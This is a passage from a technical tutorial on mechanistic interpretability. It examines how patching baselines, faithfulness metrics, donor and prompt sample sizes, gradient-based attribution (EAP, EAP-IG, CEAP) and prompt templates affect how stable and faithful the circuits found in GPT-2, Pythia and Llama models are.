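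A constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about which name is right in a particular IOI prompt, but it can supply anything that all the answers have in common. If a task always had the answer "he", the trained constants could raise the logit of "he", and a circuit that does nothing might look faithful. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but they consider this unlikely on complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

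Liu and Chen's results give some reason for caution. They tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the activations so that swapping values along it changes the answer. On the "he" or "she" task, when they planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of the method's successes came mostly from those pathways. The planted pathways were easier to use in training than the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of such successes from nearly all to under 5%.

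Optimal ablation trains a constant to preserve the output rather than change it, so it may be less prone to this problem, but Liu and Chen did not test it. They also deliberately made their planted pathways easy to exploit, so the percentages don't measure how often training would find such a shortcut in an ordinary model.

### Ratios of averages and averages of ratios

The order of averaging also matters in the metric, because dividing by a number that varies is a nonlinear operation. The IOI study's faithfulness score is a ratio of averages. A researcher could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Here is an invented example with three prompts:

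| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as % of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 400% |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.13 | 190% |

The ratio of the averages is 3.13/3.40, or 92%, while the average of the ratios is 190%. If the circuit's logit difference on the third prompt were −0.4 instead of 0.8, the ratio of the averages would fall to 80% and the average of the ratios to −10%. The third prompt largely determines the average of the ratios, even though the model has almost no preference between the two names on that prompt.

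The ratio of averages is more stable because it weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference. If $c_i$ is the circuit's logit difference on prompt *i* and $d_i$ is the full model's, then

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i d_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\right)\frac{c_i}{d_i}$$

In the example, the weights are 59%, 39% and 2%. The score therefore mostly describes the prompts on which the model is most confident, so a circuit that fails on difficult prompts can still get a high score.

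Neither method reveals errors that cancel out. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other. Both methods give a score of 100%, although the circuit is wrong by 4 on each prompt. *Causal scrubbing* uses a similar measure, the percentage of loss recovered. It compares average losses and can also be negative or above 100%. *Causal scrubbing* describes this percentage in its appendix as "not very meaningful as a fraction" and uses it mainly to compare the sizes of losses.

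Li and Janson prevent some of this cancellation when they measure how much probability a patch restores on factual prompts. They calculate the shortfall from the full model on each prompt, counting any excess as zero, before they average and divide. For the two prompts above, the shortfalls are 0 and 4, which average 2, so the score is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. The score still ignores the excess on the first prompt, so researchers have to look at the individual differences to know whether the circuit matches the model on each prompt.

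## How many prompts are needed for a stable result

A patching result depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use. Two sample sizes control how much it depends on them: *m*, the number of donor prompts in the baseline, and *N*, the number of receiving prompts whose effect scores the researcher averages. A large *N* can't make up for a baseline built from too few donors.

### Standard errors with one donor and with many

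A simple additive model shows why. Let the effect score for receiving prompt *i* and donor *j* be

$$S_{ij} = \theta + \rho_i + \delta_j$$

where θ is the average score the researcher wants to know, $\rho_i$ is the amount by which receiving prompt *i* raises or lowers it, and $\delta_j$ is the amount by which donor *j* does. Both deviations average zero over all possible prompts. Their standard deviations are *s* for receiving prompts and *d* for donors, and the researcher draws every prompt independently.

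Averaging over *N* receiving prompts reduces their contribution to the variance to *s*²/*N*, whatever the baseline. The donors' contribution depends on the design. A single donor shared by all prompts adds the same $\delta$ to every score, so averaging leaves its variance at *d*². With a fresh donor for each receiving prompt, the donors' contribution falls to *d*²/*N*. With a shared mean of *m* donors, it is *d*²/*m*. The standard error is the square root of the total variance. The table uses the invented values *s* = 1, *d* = 0.5, *N* = 100 and *m* = 25.

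| Baseline | Standard error | Value | Estimate from the scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor for all prompts | $\sqrt{s^2/N + d^2}$ | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| A fresh donor for each prompt | $\sqrt{(s^2 + d^2)/N}$ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One mean of *m* donors for all prompts | $\sqrt{s^2/N + d^2/m}$ | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the 100 scores divided by √100, the usual estimate of the standard error. With one shared donor, this estimate is about a fifth of the true value, because the donor shifts all 100 scores together without changing their spread. Going from 100 to 10,000 receiving prompts would only lower the true standard error from 0.51 to 0.50.

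Adding a donor usually takes less compute than adding a receiving prompt, which needs a separate patched run for each component. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one more receiving prompt takes 145 runs, including the unpatched one. Adding a donor takes one run, although the researcher then has to repeat any patches made with the old mean. In the example, using a mean of 100 donors would reduce the standard error to 0.11, the same as with fresh donors.

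#### What the additive model omits

A donor may have a large effect on some receiving prompts and none on others. If this interaction has variance *g*², it adds *g*²/*N* to the total variance for a single shared donor or fresh donors, and *g*²/(*mN*) for a mean of *m* donors. Both terms shrink as *N* grows, so the comparison between designs changes little.

Matched pairs don't fit the model exactly, because each donor belongs to one receiving prompt and we can't separate *s* from *d*. They behave like fresh donors, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the pair scores divided by √*N*.

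The model also assumes that the prompts are independent. Prompts from one template often give similar scores, and when they do, 100 of them provide less information than 100 prompts from many templates.

The additive model's most important omission is curvature. In that model, the expected score is the same for every *m*, and adding donors only makes the estimate more precise. In a real network, the expected score for an averaged baseline also includes the curvature term from the second-order expansion. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, so changing *m* changes the expected score as well as the precision of the estimate.

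For the IOI baseline, with seven donors per template and *d* = 0.5, the donors contribute 0.5/√7, or 0.19, to the standard error for a single template. Averaging the scores over 15 templates with separate donors reduces this to 0.5/√105, or 0.05. The curvature term doesn't shrink this way, because each template's mean still contains only seven donors.

### Faithfulness rises with the number of donors

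Miller and colleagues varied *m*, the number of ABC prompts in the mean, for the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The measured faithfulness rose steadily as *m* increased. In a post about the study, they add that about four ABC prompts were enough to reproduce the published figure of 87%.

Curvature would make the scores rise steadily with *m* if the variation that remains in a mean over few donors tends to lower the logit difference. Random variation between donors alone would scatter the scores around a constant level, with less scatter as *m* grows. The curvature explanation is an inference from the second-order expansion, and Miller and colleagues did not test it. It fits another of their results, in which replacing heads with activations from single ABC prompts (*m* = 1) gave lower faithfulness than using means over 100 prompts.

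If the curvature explanation is right, faithfulness should follow a curve of the form *A* − *B*/*m*. Here is an invented curve, 95 − 32/*m*, which passes through 87% at four donors:

| Donors in the mean | 1 | 4 | 7 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 63% | 87% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

On this curve, a researcher who used four donors and one who used 100 would report scores 8 points apart for the same circuit. Adding receiving prompts would make each score more precise but would not close the gap. A faithfulness score from an averaged baseline is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports *m*.

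### Faithfulness on individual prompts

Miller and colleagues also measured faithfulness for each prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. BABA prompts consistently scored higher than ABBA prompts, so the mix of the two patterns among the receiving prompts also affects the average.

The extreme scores arise at least partly because some per-prompt ratios have small denominators. One prompt scoring 20,000% adds 200 percentage points to an average over 100 prompts, so an average of ratios may need a very large *N* to be stable.

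Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined this on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's change between the corrupted and clean prompts it reproduced. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, the score of a circuit with 31 connections was 27 points away from the ideal 100%, and the score of a larger circuit was about 8,000 points away. They had built both circuits for that prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts can't explain these errors.

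The worst percentages tended to occur on prompts where the full model's change was small. The absolute gap between circuit and model also tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation across prompts is largely harmless and recommend the ratio of averages, which gives prompts with small changes less weight.

That probably explains the outliers, but some circuits also fail on a measure without this denominator. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the circuit's whole probability distribution with the full model's. They found ordinary IOI prompts on which the circuit behaved quite differently from the model, and they found similar failures in a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along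 with the average, which would reveal such failures.

### How much effect scores vary

Researchers searching for a circuit need stable scores for thousands of components at once. Méloux and colleagues measured how much a single connection's effect score varies between prompts, pairing each receiving prompt with a matched donor. They patched every connection in GPT-2 small on IOI and on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a year with a later one. The standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its mean.

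That is a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5. To estimate a score with a standard error of 5% of its mean, a researcher needs

$$N = \left(\frac{\text{CV}}{0.05}\right)^2$$

This gives 100 prompts for a CV of 0.5, 400 for a CV of 1, and 1,600 for a CV of 2.

That may still not be enough for a stable circuit, because whether a connection is included depends on how its score ranks against the others. Suppose two connections have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95, both with a CV of 0.5, and only one of them can be included. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, 100 prompts rank them in the wrong order about 23% of the time, and 1,000 prompts about 1% of the time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so there can be many pairs this close together near the cut-off.

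### Estimating the scores from gradients

Computing exact scores takes two runs for each connection on each prompt. For GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output metric changes as an activation changes.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies an activation's change by the gradient at one point, takes only two forward runs and one backward run to score all connections on a prompt. It assumes that the gradient stays the same between the corrupted and clean prompts. EAP-IG uses the average gradient over *K* steps between the two prompts. If $a^k$ is the activation at step *k* and $g^k$ is the gradient there, the score is

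$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

The difference matters when an activation changes most at a stage where the output hardly responds to it. The following example, from one of their proofs, has three steps and two components whose effects on the output are additive.

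| Component | Changes in activation | Gradients | True effect | EAP | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Component A changes most in the middle step, when its gradient is 0. EAP-IG spreads A's total change of 5/3 evenly over the three steps and so ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect. CEAP ranks them correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, as it is here, but most of a transformer is more complicated.

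Gradient estimates also vary more between prompts, relative to their size. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP scores generally had lower means and standard deviations than the exact scores, but a consistently higher ratio of standard deviation to mean (CV). EAP's standard deviation often exceeded its mean. By the formula above, a CV over 1 means more than 400 prompts are needed for a standard error of 5%. More prompts reduce only the random error, so they don't correct a score that is wrong on average, as EAP's is for component A.

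### Circuits from resampled prompts

The bootstrap estimates sampling error from a single dataset. The researcher draws *N* prompts at random with replacement from a dataset of *N*, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. For example, if three prompts have scores of 2, 3 and 7, the mean is 4, but a resample might contain 2, 2 and 7, with a mean of 3.67. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on many resamples and measures how much the results differ.

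Méloux and colleagues used 100 resampled datasets for each combination of model and task. They found a circuit from each dataset with EAP-IG and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. The average was 0.561, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

Circuits found on new datasets from the tasks' generators agreed more closely, with an average overlap of 0.790. The table shows the average overlap for each combination.

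| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 |
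| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks. When Méloux and colleagues compared different settings for that model and task, nearly all the circuits consisted of a single connection.

Circuit size also affects the other rows. If two circuits each have *k* connections and share all but one, their Jaccard index is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which is 0.75 for seven connections and 0.98 for 100. In the same comparison of settings, the IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 connections, so one borderline connection could noticeably lower the overlap.

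New datasets gave more stable circuits than resamples of one dataset, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust even though individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, and if they are the same size as the resamples, both should produce roughly the same variation. The two kinds of dataset may therefore have differed in size or content. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone probably doesn't explain that gap. Méloux and colleagues don't state the size of the resampled dataset, so we can't use the overlap of 0.561 to work out how many prompts would give a higher one.

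#### What the bootstrap misses

The bootstrap only reuses variation already in the dataset. If every prompt follows one template, the resamples provide no information about other templates. If the dataset contains many near-copies of a few prompts, resampling prompts individually makes the result look too certain, and it is better to resample whole groups of near-copies.

Resampling also misses error from anything the researcher holds fixed. In the example with one shared donor, resampling the 100 receiving prompts gives a standard error of about 0.10, although the true value is 0.51. Méloux and colleagues resampled matched pairs, so the donors changed along with the receiving prompts. With a shared mean, the researcher has to resample the donors as well.

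Another mistake is to treat more resamples as more data. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* uses the bootstrap to keep only connections whose scores have a consistent sign. For a connection with mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across τ resamples, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) computes the interval

$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. But $\sigma_e$ is already an estimate of the standard error, because each resample gives an average over *N* prompts. Dividing it by √τ makes the interval narrower with every extra resample, even though the researcher has no new prompts. Suppose $\mu_e$ is 0.06 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.05. The usual interval runs from −0.04 to 0.16, so the sign is uncertain. With 100 resamples, the formula gives 0.05 to 0.07, and the connection seems clearly positive. The rule may still be a useful filter,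 but the interval doesn't measure how much the score would change with new prompts.

#### Four samples of 1,000 prompts

Wu and colleagues tested stability by drawing separate samples instead of resampling one. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit from each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They used the same three tasks as above and analysed each template separately. The models were GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, all from 2023 or earlier.

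CEAP's overlap was "higher than, or at least on par with" EAP-IG's. The paper plots overlap over a range of circuit sizes and gives no single figure for the gain. CEAP circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG circuits, though not consistently more faithful, so the improvement didn't come from choosing connections irrelevant to the task. The six comparisons involve only four circuits, so one unusual sample affects three comparisons, and the standard deviation across all six gives only a rough idea of the sampling error.

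Both scoring methods received the same data, so wherever CEAP did better, part of the instability under EAP-IG must come from the scoring method. A researcher who gets unstable circuits from 1,000 prompts may gain more from a better scoring method than from more prompts.

### A procedure for checking stability

The following procedure assumes that every donor can be combined with every receiving prompt, as within one IOI template.

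1. Estimate *s* and *d* in a pilot. Patch 20 single donors into 20 receiving prompts in every combination, which takes 400 patched runs for one component. The standard deviation of the 20 donor averages roughly estimates *d*, and that of the 20 receiving-prompt averages roughly estimates *s*.
2. Keep the receiving prompts fixed and plot the result for *m* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with several independent sets of donors at each value. Shrinking scatter around a constant level is ordinary sampling error, while a trend suggests curvature. If the second-order expansion holds, plotting the result against 1/*m* gives a straight line, and its value at 1/*m* = 0 estimates the result for an unlimited number of donors.
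3. Keep the baseline fixed and plot the result against *N*. The curve may level off at the wrong value if *m* is small, because all the scores share the same donor error.
4. Split the donors and the receiving prompts into two halves each, run the analysis on each half, and repeat with other random splits. In the additive model, the standard deviation of the difference between halves is twice the standard error of the full result. With the standard error of 0.14 from the first table, the halves would typically differ by about 0.28.
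5. Bootstrap the receiving prompts with the donors fixed, then the donors with the receiving prompts fixed. In the same example, each gives a standard error of 0.10, and the two combine to 0.14. If one is much larger, that is the sample to increase.
6. Report *m*, *N* and an interval. An effect score of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.14 has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 1.08.

The two bootstraps in step 5 need very different amounts of compute. Resampling the receiving prompts only requires averaging the stored scores again. Resampling the donors changes the baseline, so 100 resamples with 100 receiving prompts take 10,000 new patched runs per component. The researcher also has to store each donor's activations instead of a running sum.

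The donor bootstrap can also reveal curvature. Resampling the donors adds about as much variation to the mean as the original sampling did, so if the expansion holds, the average bootstrap result differs from the original result by roughly the curvature term that remains at that *m*.

#### Comparing circuits

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8. Of their own eight bootstrap averages, only the 1.00 for GPT-2 small passes this threshold. Small circuits have more trouble meeting it, since two circuits of seven connections that share six have an index of only 0.75. Researchers should therefore report the circuit's size next to the overlap.

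How often each connection appears across circuits is more informative than the circuits' average overlap. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses this frequency as a stability score, but it keeps one prompt and varies the pruning settings. Méloux and colleagues varied both the data and the settings to get 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and just seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A circuit can therefore have a small stable core even when its average overlap is low.

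Researchers can also compare the scores before applying any cut-off. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared circuits for different kinds of addition problem using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same connections. The same measure would work for split halves. It avoids the problem of borderline connections, but it gives thousands of unimportant connections as much weight as the important few, so it works best alongside the Jaccard index.

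None of these measures shows that a circuit is correct. As Wu and colleagues note, a method that always returned the same circuit, whatever the task, would score perfectly on overlap.

#### Choosing m

These studies don't support a universal value of *m*. Miller and colleagues varied *m* for one circuit in one 2019 model. Méloux and colleagues and Wu and colleagues studied resampling with a matched donor for each receiving prompt, so their results don't show how many donors to average. A value of 100 is fairly common in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, estimates its means from 100 randomly selected training samples.

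Whether 100 is enough depends on *d*. To keep the donors' contribution to the standard error below *t*, the additive model requires

$$m \geq \frac{d^2}{t^2}$$

With *d* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.05, that gives 100 donors, while *d* = 2 requires 1,600 for the same precision. If the plot against *m* is still rising at that number of donors, the baseline needs more than the formula gives.

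## What happens when the averaged prompts follow different templates

Adding donors and receiving prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't help when the prompts fall into groups that the model handles differently. The average then becomes a precise estimate of a value that may not apply to any of the groups.

### A precise average that fits no prompt

Suppose a head always promotes the second name in the sentence. On BABA prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the second name is the answer, so patching the head's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by an average of 1. On ABBA prompts the first name is the answer, so the same patch lowers it by an average of 1. Within each pattern, the effect scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. These values are invented.

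| Receiving prompts | Expected average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 BABA | +1 | 0.07 |
| 50 ABBA | −1 | 0.07 |
| 100 drawn at random from both | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 drawn at random from both | 0 | 0.01 |

With 10,000 prompts, a researcher could be confident, correctly, that the head's average effect is within about 0.02 of zero, even though the head has a large effect on nearly every prompt. Circuit-finding methods usually average each connection's score over all prompts and keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero, so they would leave this head out.

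The average also depends on the mix of templates. If a share *w* of the prompts are BABA, the expected average is 2*w* − 1, so a pool with 70% BABA prompts gives 0.4, far from the typical effect on either pattern. Averaging the absolute scores would give about 1 and show that the head has an effect. But a component with no effect and the same spread of 0.5 would also average about 0.4, because taking absolute values makes the negative noise positive.

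Pooling donors has the same drawback. If a head's outputs cluster around one value on BABA prompts and another on ABBA prompts, the mean over both stays between those values no matter how many donors we add. Misaligned positions, described earlier, can cause this, but the head's outputs can also differ between ABBA and BABA prompts even though these line up token for token.

### Circuits found one prompt at a time

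Wu and colleagues tested whether real prompts form such groups by finding a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts. The prompts came from templates such as "The [noun] next to the [noun]" and "The [noun] that the [noun]". They scored every connection with CEAP, their gradient-based method, and chose a circuit size at which the average faithfulness error was below 20%. Then they computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

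The templates formed two separate groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no connections with circuits from the other group. If sampling noise alone had caused the differences, circuits within a group should have differed about as much as circuits from different groups.

The results for the other two tasks were less clear, although Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuits depend on the template there too. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they had to stop at 6,000 connections, nearly a fifth of the model's total, and the average error was still above 20%. For Greater-Than, the templates differ only in the decade of the starting year, and the circuits for decades 1 to 9 varied gradually instead of forming separate clusters.

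From these results, Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways and nobody can test them all. However, many templates can share a circuit. The 30 templates in their agreement dataset produced only two main groups. The stronger part of the argument is that a researcher can't tell in advance which group a new template will belong to, or whether it will need a third circuit.

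They also considered whether training models to have few nonzero weights could fix the problem. Such sparse models tend to have smaller circuits, so they might use one circuit for all templates. On a task of closing Python strings with the matching quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the most comparable ordinary model. Greater sparsity raised the overlap between templates, but it raised the overlap between unrelated tasks by a similar amount.

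#### Using one prompt's circuit on another

Differences between two circuits' connections matter most if a circuit found on one template fails on another. Wu and colleagues give one example, in which the two circuits have 712 and 754 connections and the overlap between them has a Jaccard index of 0.13. The scores are the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

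| Receiving prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second prompt's circuit works fairly well on the first prompt, but the first prompt's circuit fails on the second. Wu and colleagues interpret the −0.22 as a circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction, which may be too strong. In this test, every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which takes the other verb form. A circuit that did nothing would therefore reproduce the corrupted prompt's score, which is probably also negative. Without that score, we can conclude only that the circuit didn't transfer.

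### Prompt families in IOI

Patching scores depend on the donor, so the groups might partly reflect how the corrupted prompts were built. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tracing circuits without donor prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer. When one of these is a head that attends to a particular token, ACC++ splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components and removes the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the components that made those contributions.

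The circuits for individual IOI prompts still formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters mainly followed the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they followed smaller changes in wording. Grouping prompts into ABBA and BABA may therefore suit one model but miss the main division in another.

Franco and colleagues also found that the same head can receive different signals in different clusters, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads but work differently. In a comparison of IOI across four languages, the circuits largely shared components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Averaging over all four languages could blend these signals, even in a head that belongs to every circuit.

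The role of name order in GPT-2 small may help explain why Miller and colleagues (2024) measured higher faithfulness on BABA than on ABBA prompts for the same 26-head circuit. Suppose the true faithfulness were 95% on BABA prompts and 75% on ABBA prompts. A researcher who used equal numbers of both would report 85%, and one who used 80% BABA prompts would report 91%. Using more prompts would not remove this difference unless the proportions also changed.

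### When different connections do the same job

Low overlap alone doesn't show that a model computes something differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the template fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. They used four word-frequency bands and a control set of words sampled by their natural frequency.

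They found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that goes through a model's connections one by one. It patches in each connection's value from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection if the model's output barely changes. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models under five conditions, with three independent datasets for each condition, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits, then the circuits' accuracy on prompts from their own condition and from the others.

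| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency changed the circuits, since the gap in overlap was statistically distinguishable from zero in every model. But the gap was at most 0.032, and circuits from repeated runs on the same condition differed by far more than that. A researcher who compared one rare-word circuit with one common-word circuit in Pythia-1.4B would find an overlap of about 0.37 and might attribute the difference to word frequency, but two rare-word circuits would differ almost as much.

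#### The transfer test

The accuracy columns come from the transfer test, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on prompts from the other conditions. The circuits lost only 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy on average, whereas they should have failed if they carried out different computations.

That average doesn't show that transfer was better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. The pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger. Size is therefore a plausible explanation. Whatever the cause, the 20-point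 difference is a reason to publish the full table of transfer scores instead of one average.

The connections found in all five conditions recovered only 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in all models above 70 million parameters.

Another version of the test started from the common core, the connections shared by all five conditions, and added the connections described as specific to one frequency band. The gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on that band. But in all five models, the gain on that band equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. The added connections may therefore have included everything outside the core, in which case this result largely repeats the accuracy comparison in the table.

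A patching experiment that didn't use the circuits supports the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt (the donor) into another and checked whether the model gave the donor's answer. At the best layer, models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time. Donors from a different frequency band worked as well as donors from the same band, to within half a percentage point.

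#### Why equally good circuits can differ

A model often has several connections that can do the same job. Suppose a circuit needs six particular connections plus one from each of four interchangeable pairs. Removing either member of a pair changes little while the other remains, so ACDC drops one and keeps the other, and a tiny difference in the data can determine which. Two circuits that keep opposite members of all four pairs share only 6 of 14 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.43, although each has all the connections it needs.

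For this reason, low overlap is most informative when repeated runs on the same kind of prompt agree. Wu and colleagues' agreement circuits overlap substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups, but the frequency circuits don't show this pattern.

#### A task with two known mechanisms

A finding of no difference is only useful if the test can detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

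Before looking for circuits, they checked whether the rules used different parts of the network. In six of the seven models, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the table, and disabling the MLPs there did the reverse. They then ran the same circuit search and transfer test on those six.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Result of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different datasets | 0.79 | 99.9% of the original accuracy |
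| Different rules | 0.21 | 58% accuracy |

Random circuits of the same size would overlap by 0.14, and the circuits for different rules overlapped little more than that. The accuracy of 58% is also close to guessing, because the score compares the two rules' answers. The test can therefore detect mechanisms this distinct, but it may miss a partial difference in a pretrained model, where two mechanisms could share many components.

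#### Templates and word frequency compared

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies varied different parts of the prompt. Both examined subject–verb agreement in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues varied the sentence frame and found that the circuits depended on it. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one frame and varied how common the nouns were. Their circuits lost at most 2 percentage points on other frequency bands in any of the five models. The model may well use different circuits for different sentence structures but process rare and common nouns in the same way.

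We lack the full transfer test across sentence frames. The nearest result comes from the copying task, where Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten words between the two copies of the prefix. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the long and short prompts had an overlap of only 0.54, but the long-prompt circuit scored 89% on short prompts and the short-prompt circuit scored 80% on long ones. Changing the template can therefore alter the circuit's connections without preventing transfer, although removing filler is a much milder change than moving the subject of a sentence.

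### Does paraphrasing make circuits more stable?

Méloux and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the template studies. Circuits found from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799, compared with 0.561 for circuits found from bootstrap resamples of the original prompts. By this measure, rewording the prompts changed the circuit less than resampling them did. Yet Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

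The 0.561 average includes subject–verb agreement, the task with the clearest template groups, but the 0.799 average does not, because Méloux and colleagues considered that task's prompts too simple to paraphrase.

Another difference is that Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for each dataset, while Wu and colleagues found one for each prompt. Suppose template A uses connections 1 to 10 and template B uses connections 11 to 20, all equally strong. The circuit from a single A prompt and the circuit from a single B prompt then have an overlap of 0. But every dataset with equal numbers of A and B prompts gives the same 20 connections, so circuits from different datasets have an overlap of 1. Rewording the prompts doesn't change the overlap between the datasets' circuits as long as each new dataset contains both templates.

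Sampling noise may also contribute, because a bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. If each paraphrased dataset reworded all the original prompts, it would keep the same names and years and so vary less. The amount of rewording matters too, because replacing "went to" with "visited" is a smaller change than moving a clause.

The figure of 0.799 suggests that a circuit for a mixed dataset can persist when the prompts are reworded, but it doesn't show that the model uses that circuit for each phrasing. To test this, a researcher could build several datasets of equal size from each template and compare circuit overlap within templates with circuit overlap between them.

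### Comparing the remedies

#### One baseline per template

Computing a separate mean for each template keeps the baseline from falling between two groups of activations, and Wang and colleagues did this in the IOI study for that reason. However, each template then needs its own donors, so 15 templates with 100 donors each require 1,500 donor runs instead of 100.

Matched single donors achieve the same thing automatically. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses six variants of IOI, including one in the passive voice, and each corrupted prompt keeps the template and length of its clean partner. Neither approach solves the problem in the first example, because the head's scores of +1 and −1 still cancel if the researcher averages them over both patterns.

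One template may also contain more than one group, since Wang and colleagues' templates each allow both name orders.

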